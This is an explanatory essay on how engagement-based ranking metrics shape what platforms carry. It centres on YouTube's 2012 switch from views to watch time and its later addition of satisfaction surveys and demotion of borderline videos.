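# How engagement-optimizing recommenders reshaped what platforms carry

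## How a ranking metric can decide what a platform carries

Online platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) and Pinterest hold far more material than anyone could look at, so each uses software called a recommender, or ranking system, to choose what a user sees and in what order. The recommender predicts how the user will respond to each available item and orders the items by a score built from those predictions. It mostly predicts responses the platform can count, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments, shares and return visits, which the industry calls engagement.

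People at these companies choose the metric that the ranking software should increase, but almost nobody there picks individual posts for people's feeds. Different metrics favour different material, so a video site that ranks by clicks will fill up with different videos from one that ranks by minutes watched. Over some years, these differences can produce what looks like a content policy, such as favouring long videos, posts that start arguments, or short clips by strangers. Whether anyone at the company chose that policy is harder to establish, and the answer may vary by platform.

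### How a recommender builds a feed

The companies keep many details of their recommenders private, but the basic design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same design at every major platform for which public information was available. *Recommended Selves* (2026) still relies on their description.

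Automated filters first go through everything the platform could show, removing items that break the law or the platform's rules and flagging some doubtful ones for a lower position later. Millions or even billions of items may remain, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app, so a quick and fairly crude step selects a few hundred candidates. On a service built around following, these are mainly recent posts from accounts the user follows. A service that shows strangers' posts needs another method. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard one, in which one neural network turns each user into a list of numbers, another does the same for each item, and the system retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. A post that isn't selected at this stage cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have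 scored.

Machine-learning models then estimate the probability that this user, at this moment, would like each candidate, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the logic as asking how similar users responded to similar posts. The predictions rely mostly on past behaviour. Two users count as similar if they engaged with the same sort of posts, and two posts count as similar if the same sort of users engaged with them, so the models can predict well with little information about a post's subject. Engineers train these models only for accuracy, and the models don't determine whether a comment is worth more than a share.

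That judgement enters with the value model, the formula that turns the predictions into a single score. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a share × probability of a share) + …

The system then sorts the candidates from highest score to lowest. A weight can be negative, such as the weight on the chance that a user will press a button to see fewer posts of this kind. Staff may set the weights by hand or have a program search for those that most increase another measure, such as how many users come back. Staff also revise the weights. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a bigger "like" button, which draws more likes and so makes each one a weaker sign of interest.

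No large platform ranks on engagement alone. Ranking formulas also include terms for quality, such as a penalty for pages that exist only to carry advertisements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the additional terms and adjustments often number in the hundreds. Some systems replace the explicit sum with a neural network that produces the score directly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone must still assign a value to each kind of past behaviour before the network can learn from it, and these weights are less visible than those in an explicit sum.

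A last pass adjusts the order so that the feed does not show ten posts in a row from one account or about one news story. The system then records how the user reacts and uses that record as training data for later predictions. People can react only to what the system showed them, so a missing click may mean that a user had no interest in an item or that the system never showed it.

The weighted sum has no term for news, cooking or family photographs. Around 2010, by contrast, Facebook ordered its feed with a formula named EdgeRank, in which engineers set a weight by hand for each broad type of item and gave photos more weight than text. Once machine learning replaced that formula, Narayanan recounts, the mix of content depended on how often each kind drew the rewarded actions. On TikTok, for example, watching a video to the end is a strong signal, according to the company's documentation,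 and people finish short videos more often than long ones. Clips under 15 seconds still dominated the app when Narayanan wrote, although TikTok had by then dropped its limit on length. He offers the completion signal as a possible reason but has no proof. Even so, rewarding completion can favor short videos without any code that explicitly ranks them higher.

### Ranking, launching and producing

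People who argue about "optimising for engagement" often mean different things by it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximise a number, from the figures a company uses to judge its overall performance down to the terms in the ranking formula. What a platform carries depends on some of these levels and on people outside the company. It helps to distinguish three feedback loops.

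The ranking loop is the process of prediction, sorting and recording that runs every time someone opens the app. Its ranking objective is the quantity that engineers built the system to raise when it orders items for one user.

People run the launch loop, which governs changes to the ranking system itself. Managers evaluate teams and approve or refuse product changes using a goal metric, a company-level number such as daily active users (how many people open the service on a given day). Some companies also tie pay to it. To measure a change's effect on the metric, companies usually run an A/B test. They assign users at random to two groups, give the changed version to only one, and compare the groups after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the change. Moehring and colleagues estimate that a platform may run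 thousands or tens of thousands of such experiments a year and make dozens or hundreds of changes to its ranking as a result.

The ranking objective can differ from the goal metric. A system may rank posts by the predicted number of comments, while the company decides whether to keep that ranking based on whether people come back more often. An executive's denial that the company optimises for time spent may therefore be true of the ranking formula but false of how the company chooses which changes to launch, or the reverse.

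Companies also set guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a fixed limit even if it improves the goal metric. A change that increases comments might still not launch if it also increases reports of harassment. Guardrails can protect users, but they can also block well-intentioned changes that reduce usage. Facebook trained models to detect posts that users, in surveys, would call bad for the world. According to Narayanan, the first version that worked suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The count of app openings functioned as a guardrail, whether or not Facebook called it one, and it limited how far survey answers could change the feed.

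A/B tests are good at detecting quick effects on individual users, but not slow ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year. To measure slow effects, some companies keep holdout groups, users they exempt from certain changes for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues describe one such group at Facebook, whose ranking had fewer quality terms than everyone else's. After a month its members were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A team that had seen only the first month's figures would have had good reason to remove the quality terms.

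A more fundamental limit is that the test, however long it runs, assumes each user's behaviour doesn't depend on how the company treats other users. If a ranking change makes political debate coarser across a country, it affects both the users who got the change and those who didn't, so the test may show no difference between them.

The same limit hides the production loop. A producer is anyone who makes content for a platform, whether a teenager, a newspaper or a political party. Producers watch which of their posts reach people and make more of that kind; De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators moving toward formats and topics with a record of high engagement. This shift takes months or years because producers may need new skills or staff, and those who don't adapt may fail. During a typical A/B test, only part of the audience gets the changed ranking, both groups see posts drawn from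 the same stock, and producers have little reason to change what they make. They respond after the launch, when the whole audience gets the new ranking, and by then the old stock of content is no longer available for comparison.

The best evidence in favour of ranking by engagement comes from experiments in which several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent much less time on the service and returned less often, with effects that lasted for months or years. This is strong evidence about viewers choosing from a given supply of posts, but the experiments did not estimate any effect on producers. They therefore don't show what people would have made for a platform that had never ranked by engagement.

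### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, such as enjoyment or lasting loyalty. Companies use it because a goal like "keep users happy for years" doesn't help a computer choose the next post for one person, whereas a click or its absence is recorded within seconds for every item. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that companies choose engagement signals as indicators of value, but that the fit is never complete. A comment, for example, may express delight or fury. The mismatch grows when a company optimizes hard for the proxy. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government uses it for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure that becomes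 a target stops being a good measure. Ranking worsens the mismatch in two ways. Sorting by a score brings the highest-scoring items to the top, including many whose scores overstate their real value, such as a post with a misleading headline that earns a click and then disappoints. Producers then learn what earns a high score and supply more of it, including the kind that disappoints. The gap can show up in users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them. Proxies can still be useful, since some track their aim much better than others and a company can replace one that has gone bad.

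### Strategy with and without a plan

Here, a platform's content strategy means its settled pattern of favouring, paying for and building features around certain kinds of content. This definition deliberately leaves out intention. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that defining strategy in the ordinary way, as a plan made in advance, leads researchers to overlook much of what organisations do. He defined it instead as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which let him study both planned strategies and those that emerged despite leaders' intentions.

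Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, placed strategies on a scale from deliberate to emergent. At the deliberate end, leaders intend a pattern and the organisation carries it out; at the emergent end, the organisation behaves consistently in a way that nobody planned. Most real strategies lie in between. The types named in the paper include the "umbrella" strategy, in which senior managers set broad guidelines and leave the specifics to people lower down, as the management-training publisher Mind Tools summarises it. The guidelines are then deliberate and the specifics emergent. Another type is the "imposed" strategy, in which external circumstances or a powerful outsider leave the organisation little choice.

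A goal metric that executives hand down looks much like an umbrella strategy, in which leaders set broad aims and others work out the specifics. On a platform, unusually, those others include a ranking system, which has no intentions about content, and many producers who don't work for the company and never agreed to its aims.

How deliberate such an arrangement is remains open to dispute. Narayanan thinks that Facebook's engineers had very little control over the effects of their ranking system, partly by their own choice. They wanted to stay neutral between kinds of content and trusted the data to show what users wanted, so they never needed a view about what should thrive. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argue that a company makes a political choice when it adopts one metric over the available alternatives, even if that choice is part of a training formula where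 few people can contest it. The two positions are compatible, because a company can choose its metric deliberately without knowing what content the metric will bring.

American judges have faced a version of this problem in free-speech cases, because the First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to carry. Moehring and colleagues describe a late-2024 ruling in which a federal court in California let restrictions on minors' feeds take effect. The court distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as decisions about which posts to remove, from functional parts, such as optimisation for time spent. On that reasoning, a ranking system has a weaker claim to protection as speech the less it expresses anyone's view of content.

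### What would count as evidence

To place a particular platform on the scale from deliberate to emergent, one needs answers to six questions:

- What did the leaders say they wanted, and did they say it before or after the change?
- Which metric did the company adopt, and who chose it?
- What did the ranking system then promote?
- How did producers respond?
- What did the platform become, in the content it carried and the features it built?
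- Who could have reversed course, and what would it have cost them?

Some feedback loops are harder to reverse than others. An engineer with permission can change a ranking weight in an afternoon. Changing a goal metric usually requires executives, who have to explain the lost growth to investors. A publisher that has dismissed its writers and hired a video team may be unable to go back to written articles.

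If a platform's leaders named the kind of content they wanted, chose a metric because it would favour that content, and got it, then the metric only carried out their decision. The evidence that the leaders made the decision is much stronger if the metric later began to favour something else and they overrode it, accepting a visibly lower number, because sacrificing growth is harder than stating a purpose.

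Supporting the opposite conclusion, that the metric set the strategy, takes more evidence than an unwelcome result. The platform's content should have shifted in a direction that no leader had asked for, or that leaders had spoken against. There should also be evidence that the metric caused the shift, ideally an internal experiment in which engineers removed one term from the ranking formula and the content it had favoured became less common. The case is stronger if proposals to correct the shift failed because they lowered the goal metric, and if the company later paid for the favoured content and built features around it. The classification is harder when executives learn of a side effect and keep it because the numbers are good. The pattern is then hard to call unplanned from that point on, even if nobody planned it at the start.

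The timing of a change in ranking metric is weak evidence of why a company made it. Around 2012, YouTube moved from clicks to watch time (the total time users spend watching). One explanation was that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and another was that longer sessions carry more advertising. Gamba and colleagues point out that both can be true of the same events. The two explanations lead to different predictions only where the interests of viewers and advertisers conflict, so the useful evidence is what the company did in those cases.

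Two other explanations need to be ruled out. If rival platforms with different metrics turned to the same kind of content at about the same time, competition probably explains more than any one company's formula, and the company was closer to being forced into its strategy than choosing it. If users on a chronological feed saw much the same mix as everyone else, user tastes or the supply of posts may explain the mix. This second test is weaker than it looks because users on the chronological feed see posts by producers who have already adapted to the ranked feed.

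The metrics by which companies judge their ranking systems and the teams behind them matter most here, but they are the least documented. European Union law requires the largest platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders, but Moehring and colleagues found that the resulting disclosures list the signals in use and omit these metrics. Outsiders know about them mostly from leaked documents, interviews, and papers and posts by the companies' own staff. Leaks tend to cover what alarmed employees, and company accounts tend to cover what worked, so a claim supported by both kinds of source deserves much more confidence than a claim supported by only one.

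## YouTube's change from views to watch time, 2011 to 2016

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos mainly by how many clicks they drew. YouTube announced the change in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), where it compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

Creators measured their success in views, and each view gave YouTube a chance to sell an advertisement, because its advertisements then ran before videos started. In 2011 views went up a lot, and the YouTube team was happy. Cristos Goodrow, who had moved from Google's product search that February to run search and recommendations at YouTube, later told Shubhi Tandon of *Businessworld* that the increase came after engineers launched a machine-learning system to maximise views.

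Then the team looked at individual visits. In one, a viewer searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video with a compelling thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video. The video showed someone talking about the fight, so the viewer gave up within a minute and tried another. The viewer clicked on four videos before reaching the fight. Each of those clicks counted as a view, so a system built to maximise views scored higher when it placed more of these videos ahead of the fight.

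Misleading thumbnails already existed, but better prediction made them more profitable. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster that speeds a product up in whatever direction it points. This plausibly explains why the problem became urgent in 2011, but the explanation rests on his recollection of a few sessions, and he gave no figure for how common such sessions were.

### The argument for watch time

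In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, all other things being equal, the company should aim to increase the time people spent watching. He describes this in *Stretch*, a chapter that he and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, contributed to *Measure What Matters* (2018), a management book by the venture capitalist John Doerr. They were on the side that won, and the book promotes the goal-setting method they used, but they are unusually frank about what they were giving up.

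Colleagues from Google Search disliked the idea of optimizing for watch time because a search engine is meant to send people elsewhere as quickly as possible. The change would also lower views, the number that users and creators cared about. It would reduce revenue too, at least at first, because people would start fewer videos and so see fewer advertisements.

Goodrow answered with a thought experiment. Someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie, and either of two videos could be the top result. One teaches the knot quickly and precisely in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. The people from Search wanted the first video on top, but Goodrow wanted the second because he thought YouTube's job was to keep people engaged, and a viewer who only wanted the knot could still pick the short one. He added that viewers are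 "by definition" happier watching seven minutes, or even two, of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

Goodrow's boxing example shows that a click can be a bad sign of satisfaction, and watch time is plainly a better one there. His bow-tie example depends on a stronger claim, that more minutes mean more satisfaction even when the viewer came for something that takes one minute. Goodrow assumed this, with the phrase "by definition", rather than supporting it with evidence.

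Goodrow won the argument after six months, and YouTube launched the new recommendations on March 15, 2012. Views fell by about 20% in a day. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalls that colleagues felt as if they were about to have a heart attack. Creators phoned to say that the site was broken. One, whose videos Goodrow described as misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. Some executives also objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. The report puts the fall in clicks at nearly 20% and attributes it partly to people staying longer with each video.

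Total watch time soon rose, while the number of visitors stayed the same. Goodrow told Tandon that the increase was the second-largest in YouTube's history, and that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reported that average watch time rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012, but that figure probably covers only some viewing. If it covered all viewing, total watch time would have roughly tripled even after the fall in views, whereas YouTube claimed growth of about 50% a year.

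This evidence doesn't show whether viewers were better off. Views could have fallen 20% because people stopped wasting clicks on fake fight footage, or because long videos displaced good short ones. Watch time was bound to look good once the system optimized for it, just as views had in 2011.

YouTube soon applied the metric well beyond the list of suggested videos. By August 2012, when it explained the change in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube was choosing suggestions to increase the viewing that followed the next video as well as viewing of that video. In September it let more creators choose their own thumbnails, after months of testing how custom thumbnails affected watch time. In October it began to adjust search rankings to favor watch time too, and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching". Goodrow's colleagues had found his bow-tie argument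 hardest to accept for search, but YouTube had now adopted it there as well.

### A billion hours a day

At a leadership meeting in November 2012, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran YouTube's technical side, announced a new target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. He and a few colleagues had chosen the deadline shortly before he went on stage, because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 sounded odd. *Stretch* calls the target a tenfold increase. YouTube's August post had put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or more than 130 million a day, which would make the increase seven or eight times. Optimistic forecasts had YouTube reaching only 400 million hours a day by the deadline.

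YouTube's leaders saw television as their rival. Mehrotra made the goal of a billion hours sound achievable by comparing it to the world's television viewing, of which it was less than 20%. The August post had also compared YouTube with television, noting that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had a lot of growing to do. Facebook, the competitor the press was writing about by 2015, reported views and counted one after three seconds, so YouTube had not copied the watch-time metric from Facebook.

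The billion hours became the company's goal, and Goodrow writes that from then on YouTube "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". If a change might slow progress, staff estimated by how much and got internal agreement before going ahead.

YouTube made some changes even though they reduced watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent, but the company kept the change. After three months, watch time in the affected group had risen above its earlier level, making this another case in which a short test would have been misleading. The decision is evidence that YouTube's leaders would accept less watch time to avoid promoting videos they disliked, but it is one small case and the loss lasted only a few months.

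Wojcicki inherited the goal in February 2014, when growth was well behind schedule. Goodrow says that she could have gone back to views, chosen something closer to revenue, or added several goals of equal weight, and that any of these would have kept YouTube from reaching the billion on time. She kept the goal, although she describes it as a religion at YouTube "to the exclusion of nearly all else" and worried about what it might cause people to overlook. When Google's server group wanted to reopen the expensive plan for the capacity to handle all this video, she put the discussion off for three months, and by then the figures had improved.

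She also noticed that daily watch time is the number of viewers multiplied by the average time each one watches. A company can raise it by attracting new viewers or by getting existing ones to watch more, and a total of a billion hours doesn't show which happened. YouTube had done well at getting existing viewers to watch more, which she thought was easier. But the company found in its research that it had much more room to grow by attracting new viewers than by getting teenage boys to watch twice as much.

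Goodrow had told Mehrotra early on he would resign if they missed the deadline. In the last year, his engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and found about 150. If each added only 0.2% and the gains compounded, together they would have raised watch time by about 35% in a year. Presumably hardly any of them looked like a decision about what YouTube should carry. The site passed a billion hours one weekend in the autumn of 2016, and Goodrow (2017) announced it in *You know what's cool?* the following February.

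### How the ranking system predicted minutes

YouTube's engineers published their method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) just before the company reached the goal. Their system had the usual two stages, with one neural network selecting candidates and another scoring them. They write that they constantly tuned the final ranking objective, but that it was generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user, whether or not the user clicks. The deep network replaced simpler models that had already been predicting watch time.

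An invented example based on the boxing search shows what difference the objective makes. Suppose YouTube shows each of two thumbnails 1,000 times.

| | Man talking about the fight | The fight itself |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average viewing after a click | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Total viewing | 3,000 seconds | 14,400 seconds |
| Viewing per impression | 3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

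The video of the fight gets fewer than half as many clicks as the video of the man talking but almost five times the expected watch time, so it ranks well below the other video by clicks and well above it by expected watch time.

The system has to predict these totals for each user. The engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a user will click. It works with odds, meaning the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The odds of a click are 100 to 900, or about 0.11, for the talking man. They are 40 to 960, or about 0.04, for the fight, so an ordinary click predictor would rank the talking man first.

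Covington and colleagues changed how much each training example counts. An impression without a click counts once. A clicked impression counts in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, so in this example a click followed by 30 seconds of viewing counts 30 times. The odds that the model learns become

odds = total watch time ÷ number of unclicked impressions

For the talking man that is 3,000 ÷ 900, or about 3.3. For the fight it is 14,400 ÷ 960, or 15. These are close to the true averages of 3 and 14.4 seconds per impression, and the reason is simple. Write N for the number of impressions, k for the number of clicks, P for the click rate k/N, and E[T] for the average watch time per impression, with unclicked impressions counted as zero. Total watch time is then N × E[T], and unclicked impressions number N − k, so

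odds = N × E[T] ÷ (N − k) = E[T] ÷ (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

When few people click, the click probability P is close to zero and the odds are close to the expected watch time, E[T]. The network computes the logarithm of the odds. A click predictor would convert that number into a probability between 0 and 1, but YouTube's system took its exponential to recover the odds, which it used as an estimate of watch time.

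The shortcut always overestimates watch time, and the error is larger for videos that attract more clicks. At a click rate of 10%, the error is about 11%, which leaves the talking man a small and harmless advantage. At 50%, the estimate is twice the true value. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, an online tutorial, confirms this with simulated data. When one impression in a thousand led to a click, the model's estimate was within about 0.1% of the true average. When one in two did, the true average was 6.3 and the estimate was 12.6.

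The method suited a page where users ignored most of the thumbnails. A feed of short videos that play automatically has no click to predict, and *CREAD* (2024) lists the method among earlier approaches that don't carry over to such feeds. Engineers have since moved to other techniques. *DADF* (2026) surveys several, including predicting the whole range of likely watch times.

The weighting made the model better at predicting watch time. When Covington and colleagues trained a version that weighted clicked and unclicked examples equally, its error in ranking by watch time was 4.1% higher. They offered much less evidence that watch time was the right thing to predict. They stated that it captures engagement better than clicks, citing a 2014 paper on dwell time by Yi and colleagues and YouTube's own blog post of August 2012. They also acknowledged that the engineers rarely learned whether users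 were truly satisfied and had to work from noisy behavioural signals.

### Longer videos, and who could make them

YouTube told creators in March 2012 that it didn't matter whether their videos lasted one minute or one hour. This was right in a narrow sense, because the published objective contains no bonus for length. But a one-minute video can't generate more than a minute of watch time per view unless the viewer replays it. If 5% of people click on either of Goodrow's two bow-tie videos, the short one generates at most 3 seconds of watch time per impression. The funny one generates 21 seconds if viewers watch seven of its ten minutes. The short video would need a click rate of 35% to match that.

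Marketers understood the change within days. In *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012), the digital agency Bounteous told readers that the system counted the total seconds people watched, regardless of a video's length, rather than the percentage they finished.

Creators also responded quickly. By August 2012, some had told YouTube that they were making their videos shorter, hoping more viewers would finish them, while others were making theirs longer. YouTube discouraged both. Shorter videos would not help because the company was optimising for the whole viewing session, and longer ones might fail because padding drives viewers away. Counting the session also helps short videos compete, since someone who finishes one may stay to watch another. However, the formula that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 weights each click by the time spent on that video alone.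 If later viewing still counted, it must have been included elsewhere, perhaps in the tests used to decide which changes to launch.

The best measurement of a drift toward longer videos comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, rather than YouTube. Zhan, Pei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Kuaishou, studied the app in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022). In a sample of more than 20 billion records, people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months of ranking for watch time, the app's impressions moved progressively toward longer videos. The published chart omits the absolute numbers, and the study had no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed.

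The researchers attribute part of the advantage of long videos to a real effect, since a longer video can hold an interested viewer for longer, and the rest to a prediction error that reinforces itself. Examples with long watch times count for more in training, so the model gets better at predicting watch time for long videos and worse for short ones. It then shows more long videos and collects still more data about them. The researchers corrected for this by grouping videos of similar length and predicting how a user's watch time would compare with others in the group. When Kuaishou tested the correction on live users, total viewing went up, which suggests that at least part of the drift toward long videos was a mistake even by the standard of watch time.

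Watch time can also be a misleading measure of interest. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) distinguishes the time people spend watching videos that interest them from the time they spend on videos that don't, perhaps while deciding whether they like them. Both increase with the length of the video, and total watch time combines them.

There is much less evidence about genre for YouTube itself. Creators often say that short animation lost out after 2012 while gaming videos and long commentary flourished. This is plausible because an animator may need weeks to produce two minutes of video, while someone talking over a video game can record half an hour in an afternoon, and a metric that counts minutes favors the longer video. But none of YouTube's announcements of the change broke watch time down by genre, so the account depends on that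 reasoning and on creators' testimony. Creators who lost an audience were well placed to notice the decline, but they also had a motive to blame the ranking for it.

The growth of gaming on YouTube after November 2012 was at least partly planned. YouTube set measurable steps, called key results, for reaching its billion-hour goal, and one of them was to increase watch time for gaming and engagement among children. Its leaders probably chose these two areas because they expected to find more hours there. In *Stretch*, Goodrow says that the new focus particularly suited music, how-to videos, entertainment and late-night comedy clips. He gives no figures, and the list is odd if watch time simply favoured longer videos.

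Advertising rules also encouraged longer videos. According to ViewsGrowth, an anonymous guide for creators and so a weak source, creators stretched videos to ten minutes and one second, just past the length at which they qualified for mid-roll advertisements, which interrupt a video partway through. Ranking by watch time rewards every extra minute people watch, whatever the video's length, while the advertising rule rewards only passing ten minutes. A general lengthening of videos would fit either explanation, but a cluster of videos just over ten minutes points to the advertising rule.

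### Time as a sign of enjoyment, or as the aim

Goodrow has defended watch time on much the same ground for years. He told Tandon that people's time is precious, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. In a 2017 post, he called time a better way than views to tell whether a viewer really enjoyed a video. By his account, the company used watch time only as an indicator of enjoyment, which was its actual goal.

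The launch gives this some support. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views in a day and expected to lose advertising revenue at first, which is hard to explain if it wanted quick money. The large benefit to advertisers came later. In 2015 Business Insider pointed out that long viewing let YouTube place advertisements during a video, and that more time on the site meant more advertisements. *Stretch* describes a virtuous circle in which satisfied viewers bring advertising, advertising brings creators, and creators bring more viewers. The passage puts "watch time" in brackets after "more satisfied viewership", as though the two were the same.

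Critics say watch time became YouTube's goal, whatever it was meant to measure. Much of the evidence comes from the company's own people. Goodrow asked for more watch time in an email and called that the goal. YouTube set no measure of satisfaction alongside its billion-hour target, and it began to factor satisfaction into its recommendations only in 2015. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics in deciding pay as well as in designing software, which gave staff a personal reason to care about watch time. Some critics go further and blame the goal for drawing viewers into extremist politics. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* makes this argument but relies mostly on individual stories, which can't show how often this happened or whether another metric would have prevented it.

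The dispute reached court in February 2026, when Goodrow testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned him about the billion-hour goal and told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. Goodrow replied that YouTube was "not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value, according to AFP (2026). Lanier showed him company documents indicating that engagement was a priority, and had him describe features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. The jury gave its verdict the following month.

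Goodrow spoke in the present tense, and his denial may be a fair description of YouTube in 2026. Beaupré, a director at YouTube, told PPC Land that the company doesn't want to assume all time is valuable. The denial is much harder to accept for 2012 to 2016. During those years the company judged itself by hours watched, and its ranking software, according to its engineers, ordered videos mainly by expected watch time. The tabloid videos show that YouTube's leaders were willing to make exceptions, but they first had to measure how many hours of watch time each one would lose.

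## YouTube after 2015: adding satisfaction and responsibility to watch time

From 2015, YouTube's leaders tried to correct the flaws of watch time as a metric. They changed the metric by surveying viewers about videos and training the ranking system to predict their ratings. They also overrode it by demoting kinds of video they didn't want to promote, even when viewers liked them. It matters which of these changed the platform, because only the surveys test whether a company can redirect a platform by measuring something better.

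### Asking viewers what they thought

Goodrow explained the reason for the surveys in the *Cristos Goodrow* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had once flicked through television channels late at night and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed. Measured by watch time, an evening like that is a success. YouTube therefore began to survey people after they watched something, and trained its system to predict which videos they would give four or five stars the next day.

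YouTube calls the resulting measure "valued watchtime". The company says it surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching only if the rating is four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so a model predicts the answers they would have given. Staff keep some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

Suppose, for example, that the system expects someone to watch one video for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of a high rating, and another for 8 minutes, with a 90% chance. Ranking by watch time puts the longer video first. If the rating doesn't depend on how long the person watches, expected valued watch time is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes for the longer video and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 minutes for the shorter one, so ranking by that measure puts the shorter one first. But a one-minute video that everybody loves still scores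 only 1. If YouTube ranked by this measure alone, the surveys would address time that people regret but not Goodrow's bow-tie problem. YouTube also counts likes, shares and dislikes, and their importance varies by person, so a share means little from someone who shares everything.

YouTube took longer to change its company goals than its recommender. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, quote a spokeswoman who dated the recommender's "focus on satisfaction" to 2016, when YouTube was still pursuing its billion-hour watch-time goal. Their unnamed sources said that YouTube had since introduced two internal metrics. One, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. The other extended watch time to all time spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. Both metrics affected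 search results, advertising and creators' pay as well as recommendations, but in April 2019 YouTube still hadn't settled how to calculate quality. It declined to comment on the metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that surveys and likes mostly record the views of people who chose to watch. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. Organised groups can also drive up dislikes, as viewers did on YouTube's own review of 2018 in protest at its policies. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat. With a more accurate measure of satisfaction, YouTube would recommend that video to that person with more confidence.

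### Borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false claims about 9/11. The change would apply to less than 1% of the videos on the site, starting with a very small set in the United States. The videos would stay up, and people could still find them through search or subscriptions.

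Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on how recommendations led viewers toward such material. Bad press may well have influenced the timing, but YouTube can hardly have designed the change overnight. It had blocked recommendations of racy and violent videos since 2011, before it adopted watch time, and advertisers had been boycotting the site since March 2017.

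People decide which videos count as borderline, and software applies their decisions to the rest of the site. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, up to nine outside evaluators judge each sampled video using public guidelines, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube uses models trained on the evaluators' judgements to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. Goodrow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that YouTube instructs evaluators to favour scientific consensus and demonstrated expertise. YouTube also uses a separate authoritativeness score to rank established sources higher on news topics, where it says the quality of information matters "much more than engagement". This is a deliberate content strategy, since YouTube's leaders named what they wanted more and less of, had guidelines written and changed the ranking to match.

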